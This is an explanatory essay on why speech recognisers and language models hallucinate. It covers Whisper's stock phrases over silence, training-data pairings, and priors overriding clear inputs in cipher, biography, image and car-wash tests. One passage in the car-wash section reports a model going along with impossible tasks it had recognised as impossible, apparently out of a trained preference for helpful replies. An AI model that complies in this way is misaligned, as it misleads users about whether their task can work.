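In 2025, the year before they published *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech, with the language set to English and greedy decoding. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, or about 121,000. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.32%, and the ten most common outputs made up more than half. A set of 1,270 repeated strings made up 67.08% of the outputs, and nearly all the others occurred only once.

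Suppose a forecaster has only this list and knows that a recording will produce text. Always predicting "thank you" would be right about a quarter of the time. Two guesses per recording would include the right answer 35% of the time, and ten guesses would include it more than half the time. Guessing all 1,270 strings would include it at most 67% of the time. If the forecaster didn't know whether a recording would produce text, the best single prediction would be an empty transcript, which would be right 59.7% of the time, while "thank you" would be right 10% of the time.

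These figures are slightly inflated because they test the list on the recordings it came from. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) merged four public lists, including this one, into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the merged list. The figure was 72.1% for Whisper turbo, a version with a much shallower decoder.

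The 40.3% is also much lower than the nearly 100% that Wang and colleagues found on city sounds. Part of the difference comes from what counts as text. On 42 recordings of room tone, Zolkepli found that large-v3 always produced output, but the output contained words only 61.9% of the time, because it can be a single full stop. The 2025 test standardised its transcripts, which removes punctuation. The kind of sound also matters. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) left Whisper's silence filter on, and large-v3 still produced text for 76% of city sounds but only 21% of recordings from FSD50K, a broader collection of sound effects.

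None of this shows which frequency the phrases follow, since "thank you" is common by almost any measure. Another frequent output, "subtitles by the amara org community", is more informative. Amara is a website where volunteers subtitle videos. Barański and colleagues scored the outputs with an n-gram model, which estimates how probable a text is from how often its short word sequences occur. The line scored as very improbable in general English, yet Whisper wrote it repeatedly, so its frequency in general English can't be the explanation. It could still be common in the subtitle files that Whisper learned from, which means the score doesn't rule out overall frequency in the training transcripts.

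### Why the outputs are so short

Even "thank you" may be less of a general fallback than it looks. OpenAI cut Whisper's training audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the transcript text that fell within it (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Thirty seconds of speech contains about 75 words at an ordinary 150 words a minute, so a segment whose entire transcript is "thank you" must be mostly silence, music or speech that nobody transcribed.

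In an average transcript, more words would follow "thank you". A greedy decoder stops there only if the end marker is the most probable next token, so something in the input must have made stopping likely. The output therefore resembles the text that went with quiet segments more than it resembles a typical transcript. But the input may determine only the length, with the choice among short phrases then depending on overall frequency.

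Whisper's silence filter also affects which inventions people see. The model was trained to predict a special marker for segments without speech, but Radford and colleagues found that the marker was not reliable enough alone. Their rule treats a segment as silent only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the generated tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. If the marker has a probability of 0.9 but the tokens of "thanks for watching" typically have 0.8 each, the phrase stays in the transcript. Because the filter removes only inventions with low token probabilities, the surviving text is more stereotyped than the model's unfiltered output.

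Barański and colleagues also found that Whisper could produce different text for the same sound when they cut it to a different length. Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds, so cutting a sound also changes how much silence follows it. Neither overall frequency nor a single ranking of phrases for "no speech" could predict these changes in the text. The relevant similarity between inputs must be more specific than whether somebody is speaking.

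The list still has a practical use. The researchers put its most common phrases into a "Bag of Hallucinations", which has 294 entries in the public release, and deleted those phrases and any loops from finished transcripts. This lowered the word error rate on speech mixed with non-speech sounds. But it can also delete real speech, since people do say "thank you". On recordings with speech, Zolkepli found that roughly 18% to 22% of outputs exactly matched the merged list, and concluded that a blocklist works only once the audio is known to be blank.

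### Credits over silent endings

The case for a learned pairing is stronger in other languages. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* collects examples from a discussion among Whisper users. One user reported that complete silence in Arabic always came out as "Translation by", followed by a particular translator's name. In German, one user got a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF dated 2017, although another got "Vielen Dank" ("thank you very much"). Romanian transcripts sometimes ended with a reminder to like and subscribe.

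Overall frequency would explain the Arabic output only if one person's credit were the most common short text in all the Arabic transcripts, ahead of every greeting and expression of thanks. It is more plausible that the credit was the most common text over silence. One user suggested that Whisper learned to associate silence with credits because subtitlers often add them at the end of a file, where the video has only music, applause or silence.

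This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the corpus. Radford and colleagues say only that the audio and its transcripts came from the internet, but their description is consistent with the idea. They kept some of the segments without speech and used the no-speech marker as the target. If a subtitle file showed a credit during a silent segment, their procedure would presumably have paired the silence with the credit instead. They removed near-duplicate transcripts, but two films with different dialogue and the same closing credit would not look like duplicates. Most languages also had less than 1,000 hours of audio, so in some of them one busy subtitler could have supplied a noticeable share of the silent endings.

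One user ran Whisper on BBC music programmes and got transcripts containing strings such as "StSq2 2.60" and "FCSp4 3.20", which the user traced to the notation on figure-skating score sheets. Skaters often perform to classical music, so competition videos could have paired that music with on-screen scores. This is only one person's report, but such a pairing would easily explain the strings. Their overall frequency would not, because they must be extremely rare in transcripts.

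### When there is speech to transcribe

Sign-offs are not tied to silence alone, because Whisper also produces them over speech. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television news programme, in Amharic, that Whisper repeatedly transcribed as the ending of an online video. From about ten minutes in until nearly the thirtieth minute, the first large version repeatedly produced one English line asking viewers to subscribe. Large-v3's transcript included an invitation to leave questions in the comments and, later, a line thanking viewers for watching.

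Amharic is among the languages that Whisper handles worst. Zolkepli measured large-v3's character error rate in Amharic at 1.81, which means it made more errors than there were characters in the correct transcript. The speech may therefore have been as uninformative to the model as silence. This suggests that the relevant category is recordings from which the model could extract no words, which is broader than silence but narrower than all training data. In the training data, these might include credits over music and speech with an unrelated transcript. Kang and colleagues' account predicts that the model would fall back on the text that went with such examples.

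The repetition in the Amharic transcript needs a third explanation. Whisper can use the text from one 30-second window as context for the next, so once it has written one request to subscribe, its own words make another more likely. This can explain twenty minutes of the same line even if the first request came from a faulty pairing.

The invented text changes again when a recogniser gets part of the speech right. HALAS, a dataset that Barański and colleagues built in 2026, covers four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models, all transcribing companies' earnings calls. The researchers chose 3,611 short segments on which the recognisers disagreed strongly, and paid annotators to mark any text that did not correspond phonetically to the audio. This selection makes the hallucination rates unrepresentative, but the invented text is still useful.

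The ten most common phrases made up 55% of each recogniser's hallucinations on average, ranging from 34% to 83%. Thirteen phrases appeared on all seven lists, and none was a video sign-off. Most were fillers such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", but "ahead" and "question" were also among them, which suit a call where an operator tells analysts to go ahead with their questions. Large-v3 was tested both here and in 2025 with the same training data, and so the same overall phrase frequencies, so the change in its hallucinations must have come from the recordings.

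The researchers believe that none of the seven recognisers had trained on these earnings calls, so they probably hadn't stored the transcripts. Some of the words might instead reflect speech just outside a badly cut segment, or the general sound of a business call. In either case, the input still influenced the output.

"You" also appears in the output of another kind of model, one that describes audio. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for these models, examined two silent clips. For one clip, the output of both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni included somebody saying "you". For the other, the smaller model's output included the nonexistent line "I'm gonna be a daddy". Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly detected no speech in either clip.

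### Violence, medicines and recipes

Whisper's invented text includes more than stock phrases. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's transcription service, on 13,140 segments of recorded interviews. About two-fifths of the segments came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the audio twice, in April and May 2023, and found 187 segments that produced hallucinations in at least one run. In total, 312 transcriptions contained invented text, or about 1.4% averaged over the dataset.

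Of these 312, 19% involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes about groups of people. Another 13% contained invented names, relationships or health conditions. Only 8% fell into the category that includes thanks to viewers, video presenters' language and website links. In one case, the speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had "killed a number of people". In a separate recording, Whisper invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024).

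The 8% probably understates how common sign-offs were, because Koenecke and colleagues looked for candidates in segments where the two runs differed by several tokens. They would have missed "Thank you for watching!" if Whisper wrote it both times. The 2025 test on non-speech sounds was well suited to finding stock phrases, because it used settings that make the output repeatable and ranked phrases by how often they recurred. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and their percentages can't be compared directly.

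Much of the invented text also continues the subject of the interview. After one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl in the April run, and something about dipping sticks in egg wash in the May run. The words already in the transcript are enough to suggest a recipe, even if neither recipe is common in the corpus, and there is no sign that the recording resembled one from a cookery programme. This fits the third explanation, with the decoder continuing from the genuine speech.

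Koenecke and colleagues were surprised that the text changed between runs, because they had left the randomness setting at its default of zero. The decoding procedure that Radford and colleagues published for Whisper may explain this. It starts without randomness, but if the result is too improbable or too repetitive, it tries again with random sampling, increasing the randomness in steps. If OpenAI's service used the same procedure in 2023, it would have applied the most randomness to the most difficult segments.

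Sampling can produce a bizarre story even when no particular bizarre story is probable. Suppose that at every step, words that don't suit the context have a combined probability of 10%. A greedy decoder would never choose one as long as a suitable word is more probable. But twenty sampled words have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one, and the words after it must then continue from it. "Terror knife", in the umbrella transcript, looks more like a result of this process than like a phrase from a training transcript.

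Pauses seem to affect when Whisper hallucinates more than they affect what the hallucinations contain. Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. The recordings that led to hallucinations were 29% non-vocal on average, compared with 26% for the rest. The difference is small, but the association remained after adjustment for speakers' ages and other characteristics.

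The researchers also tried the 187 segments on systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable fabrications, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors. Nvidia's recognisers also fabricated text in HALAS, which counts against the conclusion. The researchers' evidence for the origin of the sign-offs is not very direct either. They cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, but those transcripts were Whisper's output, and the reports don't establish what Whisper itself was trained on.

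### Changing the training data

Outputs provide only limited evidence without the training corpus, but OpenAI ran one relevant intervention while developing Whisper. Early versions tended to guess speakers' names, almost always wrongly. Radford and colleagues explain that many training transcripts named the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. They briefly fine-tuned the models on transcripts without such names, and the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence that the names in the transcripts caused the models to invent names. But the new data made names rarer both overall and alongside every kind of recording, so the result is consistent with the models having followed either frequency.

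Zolkepli's fine-tuning experiments, which compared 33 pairs of models based on large-v3, come closer to separating the two explanations. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary speech and on many recordings of noise, music and silence with empty transcripts. The other was trained on the same data plus 22,845 synthetic speech recordings of phrases from the hallucination list, each with its correct transcript. Phrases such as "thank you for watching" were therefore far more common in the second model's training data, but only as transcripts of speech that contained them. The added recordings also reduced the share of training examples with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%.

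The second model wrote words for fewer of the 4,421 voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, with a median reduction of about 12 percentage points. If overall frequency determined what a model writes over silence, the extra phrases should have made the problem worse. In the other two pairs, the first model wrote words for fewer of the recordings, but it had also become much worse at recognising real speech. The best of the models with spoken phrases wrote words for 47.8% of the voice-free recordings, compared with 99.9% for the original Whisper. It also recovered 82.7% of the phrases when a voice really spoke them, up from 69.8%.

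A model can thus become more likely to write a phrase in response to speech and less likely to write it in response to silence. However, Zolkepli counted all outputs that contained words, not just those with these phrases. The fine-tuning also lasted only 1,000 steps and started from a model that had already learned from OpenAI's corpus. The results show that fine-tuning can weaken the original pairing of text and silence, but they don't show how that pairing arose.

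### A test on an open corpus

On the present evidence, the text that went with similar inputs explains credits, skating scores and the change in vocabulary on earnings calls better than overall frequency does. Overall frequency may still affect which short filler appears when several would fit. Neither explains the violent or rambling inventions well, since those depend more on earlier words and perhaps on random sampling.

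To test this directly, researchers would need a corpus they can search and alter. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, released the identifiers of 17 million transcripts and three million hours of English audio from the internet, along with models that use Whisper's architecture. Their original pool includes transcripts that don't match the audio, and they also published the filtered set they used for training.

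Researchers could first count how often each short line appears in the training set, both across all segments and across segments without speech. They could then run the released models on silent recordings and see which count better predicts the output. The training segments must include the quiet parts of the recordings, because cutting audio to the speech can hide the problem. When Zolkepli searched for clips that made large-v3 loop or produce text for non-speech audio, 54.70% of clips from AudioSet qualified, compared with 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech. Both datasets contain YouTube audio, but GigaSpeech's clips are cut to the speech.

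Counts alone would still leave some doubt, since a line that is common over silence may also be common overall. Retraining would remove it. Researchers could invent three sentences that occur nowhere in the corpus and add them as follows:

| Sentence | Copies added | Audio paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Different voices speaking the sentence |
| B | 1,000 | Silence |
| C | 1,000 | Speech in a language absent from the training data |

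They would then test the model on new silent recordings and new speech in the unknown language. If overall frequency determines the output, sentence A should be most probable for both, because it is ten times as common as either B or C. If the model has learned specific pairings, B should be most probable for silence and C for the unknown language. If B and C are about equally probable for both kinds of input, that would mean the model treats all uninformative recordings alike and produces whatever text came with them in training, as the Amharic broadcast suggests.

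The experiment should measure the probability of each sentence as well as the model's output, because most silent segments have empty transcripts and the model may often write nothing. Researchers should also swap the sentences between roles and retrain, in case one wording is easier to learn. The smallest OLMoASR model has only 39 million parameters, which makes repeated training more practical. Ngo and colleagues removed recordings that weren't in English, so the researchers would have to supply the foreign speech.

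## Whether training habits can override a clear input

Silence and gibberish give a model little information, so its output follows habits from training. But models sometimes give the usual answer even when the input clearly requires a different one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 encrypted sentences and told it how to decode them. One sentence decoded to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". The input fully determined the correct answer, because the cipher allows only one decoding.

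Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For two candidate words and an input x, it can be written as

p(own|x) / p(owl|x) = [p(own) / p(owl)] × [p(x|own) / p(x|owl)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the input fits one word than the other. Suppose "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their", and the model's reading of the encrypted letters favours "owl" by 100 to 1. After combining the two ratios, "own" is still 100 times as probable as "owl".

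A strong enough prior can therefore outweigh good evidence. However, a model that never used the encrypted letters would also write "own", so the error alone doesn't show whether the model used them. One way to test this is to measure the log odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence that the model uses should shift the log odds even when the shift is too small to change the answer, while evidence it ignores should leave them unchanged.

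### Unlikely answers to a simple cipher

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site and made less probable versions by replacing words with unexpected ones and then shuffling the order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding procedure was the same. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 53% when it was an improbable one.

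The "owl" sentence comes from a further test that used ordinary sentences with one word changed in each. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the usual word more often than the correct one. They generally decoded much of the rest of the sentence, so they were using the input.

In principle, the prior shouldn't matter here, because only one sentence fits the encrypted text. But McCoy and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some likelihood to several sentences, and the prior then helps to choose among them. An input that is clear to a person may therefore be less clear to the model. Their results with a rarer cipher, which moves letters ten places, support this. GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 68.4 single-letter edits, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and were often famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university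 professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Its errors changed from single likely words to entire familiar texts when it had learned the cipher less well.

The relevant prior also depends on the rest of the prompt. When given a message encoded by shifting each letter two places, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the instructions were about decoding a message.

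*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering. Reasoning largely removed the disadvantage of rare tasks, but not that of unlikely answers. On the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, accuracy rose from 3% for GPT-4 to 99.9% for o1. But o1's accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. That gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's, even though o1 was far more accurate overall. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

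### A French athlete from Tokyo

The model had to work out the evidence in the cipher tests, whereas Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, used inputs that state the fact outright. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, leaving everything else unchanged, including the stated nationality. They then had the models BART and PEGASUS summarise the altered paragraphs.

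One altered biography described Naoki Tsukahara as "a former athlete from France" who had won several French sprint titles. In BART's summary, he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The invented French mother suggests that the model used the word "France", but only as a detail in a biography of a Japanese athlete.

The researchers also measured the prior separately by giving the pretrained model a name with no biography and checking whether it could fill in the person's country. The table compares BART's results on this test with its errors in summaries.

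| Origin of the name | Country guessed correctly from the name alone | Summaries that replaced the stated nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% |

The stronger the association between a name and a country, the more often it displaced the stated fact. Across individual countries, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.8 for both models. This is some of the best evidence that priors override clear inputs, because the strength of the prior, measured without the input, predicted where the errors would occur.

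The gap remained when names from outside Wikipedia replaced those of notable people, whose biographies the models might have memorised, so memorisation doesn't explain the pattern. With the new names, the error rates were 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

How closely a model follows its source also matters. PEGASUS copied longer stretches of the biographies and replaced the nationality in only 4.6% of its summaries for people with Asian names. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters in BART, its error rate for Asian names fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. Training BART on other news collections also reduced the errors, but they still correlated strongly with the prior (0.91 and 0.94). These changes seem to have made the models rely more on the source without changing the associations, so they made fewer errors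 of much the same kind.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues ran a similar test with images. They altered familiar subjects, for example by adding a leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. All five were right every time about unaltered images. With altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual count. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

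The models' image encoders may have captured the change. A simple classifier trained on encoder activity got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. Outsiders can't inspect the encoders of commercial models, so this result must come from other models. The classifier might also have picked up traces of the editing instead of the number of legs. If it did detect the number of legs, that information was lost somewhere between the encoder and the answer.

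Removing the background from the images helps show how much the prior contributed, because it left the altered detail in place but presumably made the subject harder to recognise. The share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, while accuracy rose only to 38.14%. Other wrong answers therefore replaced roughly half of the usual answers that disappeared. The prior explains why the models said "four" so consistently, but many of them couldn't count the legs reliably even when they were less likely to say it.

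In ordinary life, the usual answer is very likely to be right. If one in a million pictures of pumas shows five legs, and a model wrongly detects a fifth leg in one picture in a thousand, then a picture that seems to show five legs almost certainly shows four. The model goes wrong because the researchers chose pictures from the rare exceptions. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, much better than the models.

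Not every error of this kind comes from training. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models could not have learned these grids in training, because the researchers had invented them. Apparently, a regular pattern within the input can also bias a model's answer about an exception toward the pattern.

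The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed the opening of a prompt from "In this picture" to "On the road". The model's score for the word "car" rose, both for a picture with a small car in it and for a blank image.

### Scientists who are easily confused

A model may also have learned the decisive fact but fail to use it because a more common association crowds it out, which some researchers call knowledge overshadowing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The model may answer "Einstein" because so much text links him with the theory. The paper also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who trace hallucinations to dominant associations that outweigh faithful ones.

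To test the idea, researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists and selected the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, both Einstein and Edward Witten fit the description of a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, but the added fact that this person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics rules out Einstein. The researchers had 2,925 questions after removing faulty ones.

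They asked each question in two ways, once with only the two names and once with full profiles of both scientists. In separate conversations, they also asked whether the decisive fact was true of each scientist (for example, whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize and whether Witten did). The table gives the error rates.

| Model and setting | Names only | Names only, both facts known | Profiles supplied |
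|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
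| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain most of these errors. The figures somewhat overstate how often the models knew both answers, since a model that guesses on two yes-or-no questions gets both right a quarter of the time.

The last column limits what the study shows about clear inputs. When the prompt gave only the names, the model had to recall which scientist had won which prize, so the prompt didn't contain all the evidence. Once the profiles supplied that information, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. The difficulty for these models was recalling the fact when it was needed, and common associations rarely overrode a fact stated in the prompt.

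### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem about why the common association wins. They suppose that a model picks out a cue k in the prompt z, links it with a task t, and then produces an answer y. Stars mark the correct route, and the letter s marks a "shortcut" that was more frequent in training. If π(k, t) is the frequency of a pair in the training data, the theorem states that

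P(yₛ|z) / P(y*|z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ|z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y*|z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

where ≳ means "approximately at least". The shortcut answer is then at least about as probable as the correct one.

The theorem shows that training habits would override the prompt if the model ignored the evidence in it, but can't show that the model does ignore it. Two of the assumptions state that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two cues and two tasks, nothing else in it changes the odds between them, which sets the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule to 1. The more frequent route must then win, just as scripture wins when the input is uninformative. A further assumption makes the shortcut route at least as confident in its answer as the correct route.

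The results suggest that the models did not usually ignore the decisive fact. The rest of each description broadly fitted both people, so a model that ignored this fact should have been right about half the time. The models were right between 63% and 97.5% of the time.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are a simplification. Their appendix has a more useful version, in which the prompt can make any route up to B times more or less probable. The prompt can then shift the odds between two routes by at most a factor of B², so the shortcut remains more probable if its prior odds are higher than that. If B is 10, those odds would have to exceed 100 to 1. The "owl" example follows the same reasoning. Nobody has measured B or the prior odds for these questions.

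The study's only test for a general frequency effect found the opposite. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong 8.20% of the time in those cases and 13.52% otherwise. Models probably know more about famous people, which would make a famous wrong candidate easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts must be specific associations, such as one between a person and an award. That is plausible, but they had no access to the training data, so they could not count these associations.

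The models answered ten questions incorrectly in all eight settings. If the four model families made errors independently, we would expect fewer than one such question. Associations common across training sets could explain the overlap, but so could a few faulty questions.

### Walking to the car wash

Hu and colleagues' theorem also covers everyday choices. Their best-known example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026: if a car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? You have to drive, because the car must be there, but many models recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models consistently answered correctly in a follow-up test.

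Hu and colleagues wrote 500 two-option questions of this type with the help of GPT and Claude. In one, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the model must choose between towing the trailer there and walking over without it. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The prompts contained the relevant facts, but the models had to infer what those facts required.

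Li and colleagues tested whether models use the constraint that the car must be at the car wash. For seven open models, they calculated log p(walk) − log p(drive) at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. A model that fully applied the constraint would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, while one that did not use it would score the two trips alike.

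None of the seven models did either. In each model, the preference for walking fell similarly with distance for both trips, but it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The average shift ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 on the log scale, which divides the odds of walking by between about 7 and 24,000. So the models had used the evidence, but in six of them the preference for walking short distances outweighed it, and they didn't switch to driving until the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

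The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, was right because its bias towards walking was weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away, the bias was only 0.9 on the log scale, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. A typical shift of 2.5 on that scale changes the odds to about 5 to 1 for driving. Like the other models, it combined the same two factors and did not treat the constraint as decisive.

Li and colleagues also wrote 500 broader prompts and tested 14 models on them. Some questions came in three versions that differed in the strength of a misleading cue, and average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. This is also consistent with models weighing a prior against evidence. But a sensible adviser would say "drive" however close the car wash was, so the fault lies less in preferring to walk short distances than in letting that preference outweigh the need to bring the car.

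The log-odds experiment made the models answer immediately, but their answers can change if they state the goal first. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the plain question 20 times and never got the right answer. Accuracy rose to 85% when a prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, but only to 30% when the prompt instead gave details about the car and where it was parked. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given that structured prompt alone, answered correctly all 100 times and always mentioned that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt like those used in commercial products, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 30%. As with the scientists, the model had the knowledge, but whether it used it depended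 on the rest of the prompt.

### Reasoning, newer models and trick questions

Several results suggest that models usually follow a clear input over their training habits if they have time to reason. Reasoning cut the error rate on the scientists by more than 70% for both Claude and DeepSeek. But it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse. On the altered images, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then declined.

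Some of the tests also make models look worse than they would in ordinary use. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, hidden among irrelevant numbers. The researchers tested each draft on a strong model, kept those that made it fail, and rewrote many of the others to hide the trap better. The best of the 12 models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers point out that, because of this selection, the figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use.

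GLM-5.1 went along with the task in 86.2% of the SaliTrap answers in which it recognised the problem. A habit of overlooking the constraint can't explain these failures. They look more like the result of training that rewards helpful replies over objections.

Training habits can also produce correct answers. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed in one fact, such as "couch" changed to "lamp" so that the object was no longer too heavy to carry. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. The figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for people. If a test included only questions with a hidden constraint, some of this excess caution would be mistaken for understanding. The same problem affects attempts to fix the errors with better prompts. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model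 that Li and colleagues tested clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart.

Newer models are generally better, but not on every test. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, against 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, against 41.2% for GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 14.4%, while the older DeepSeek R1 avoided 23.8%. On Li and colleagues' paired questions, however, V4 Pro came first and was the only model to distinguish the two versions better than people did. The newest models tested date from the middle of 2026, so these error rates may overstate those of the models in use at the end of the year.

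## How far the content of a failure can be predicted

Ladhak and colleagues could tell from a name alone which biographies BART was likely to get wrong, but few errors are that easy to predict. How well anyone can predict an error depends on how exact the prediction has to be and on what they know about the model. There are four useful levels of exactness, illustrated here with a translation model that produces scripture.

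| Level | Example of a forecast | What the forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A fluent sentence, not a loop or garble | The architecture and decoding settings |
| Domain | Something that sounds like scripture | The subjects in the training corpus |
| Phrase | A mention of the "sons of Gershon" | Which texts went with similar inputs in training |
| Exact string | One particular sentence, word for word | The trained model, run on similar inputs |

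A forecast can be right about the kind of text a model will produce but wrong about the exact words. For example, a forecast of scripture would have been right about Google's sentence on 150,000 Gershonites, but a forecast of an actual Bible verse would have been wrong, because the sentence does not appear in the Bible.

### Invented references

Form is usually the easiest level to predict, because it depends on things that developers publish. For example, a recogniser without a language model tends to produce garble rather than sentences when it fails. Academic references are another simple case. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that they follow rigid templates, which language models can easily imitate.

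Models imitate real references imperfectly. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up the 69,557 results in three databases. Naser then trained a classifier on 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. From the text alone, it separated confirmed references from unconfirmed ones with an AUC of 0.876, and it averaged 0.834 on models it had not been trained on. "Et al." appeared in 5% of unconfirmed references and 22% of confirmed ones.

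However, many of the unconfirmed references were probably real. Naser scored each one from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a database entry and counted everything below 80 as a hallucination. Of these, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 of them, it found 71. Lowering the cut-off to 65 changed the range of hallucination rates from 11.4%–56.8% to 9.3%–23.8%. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise real papers that the models cited inaccurately.

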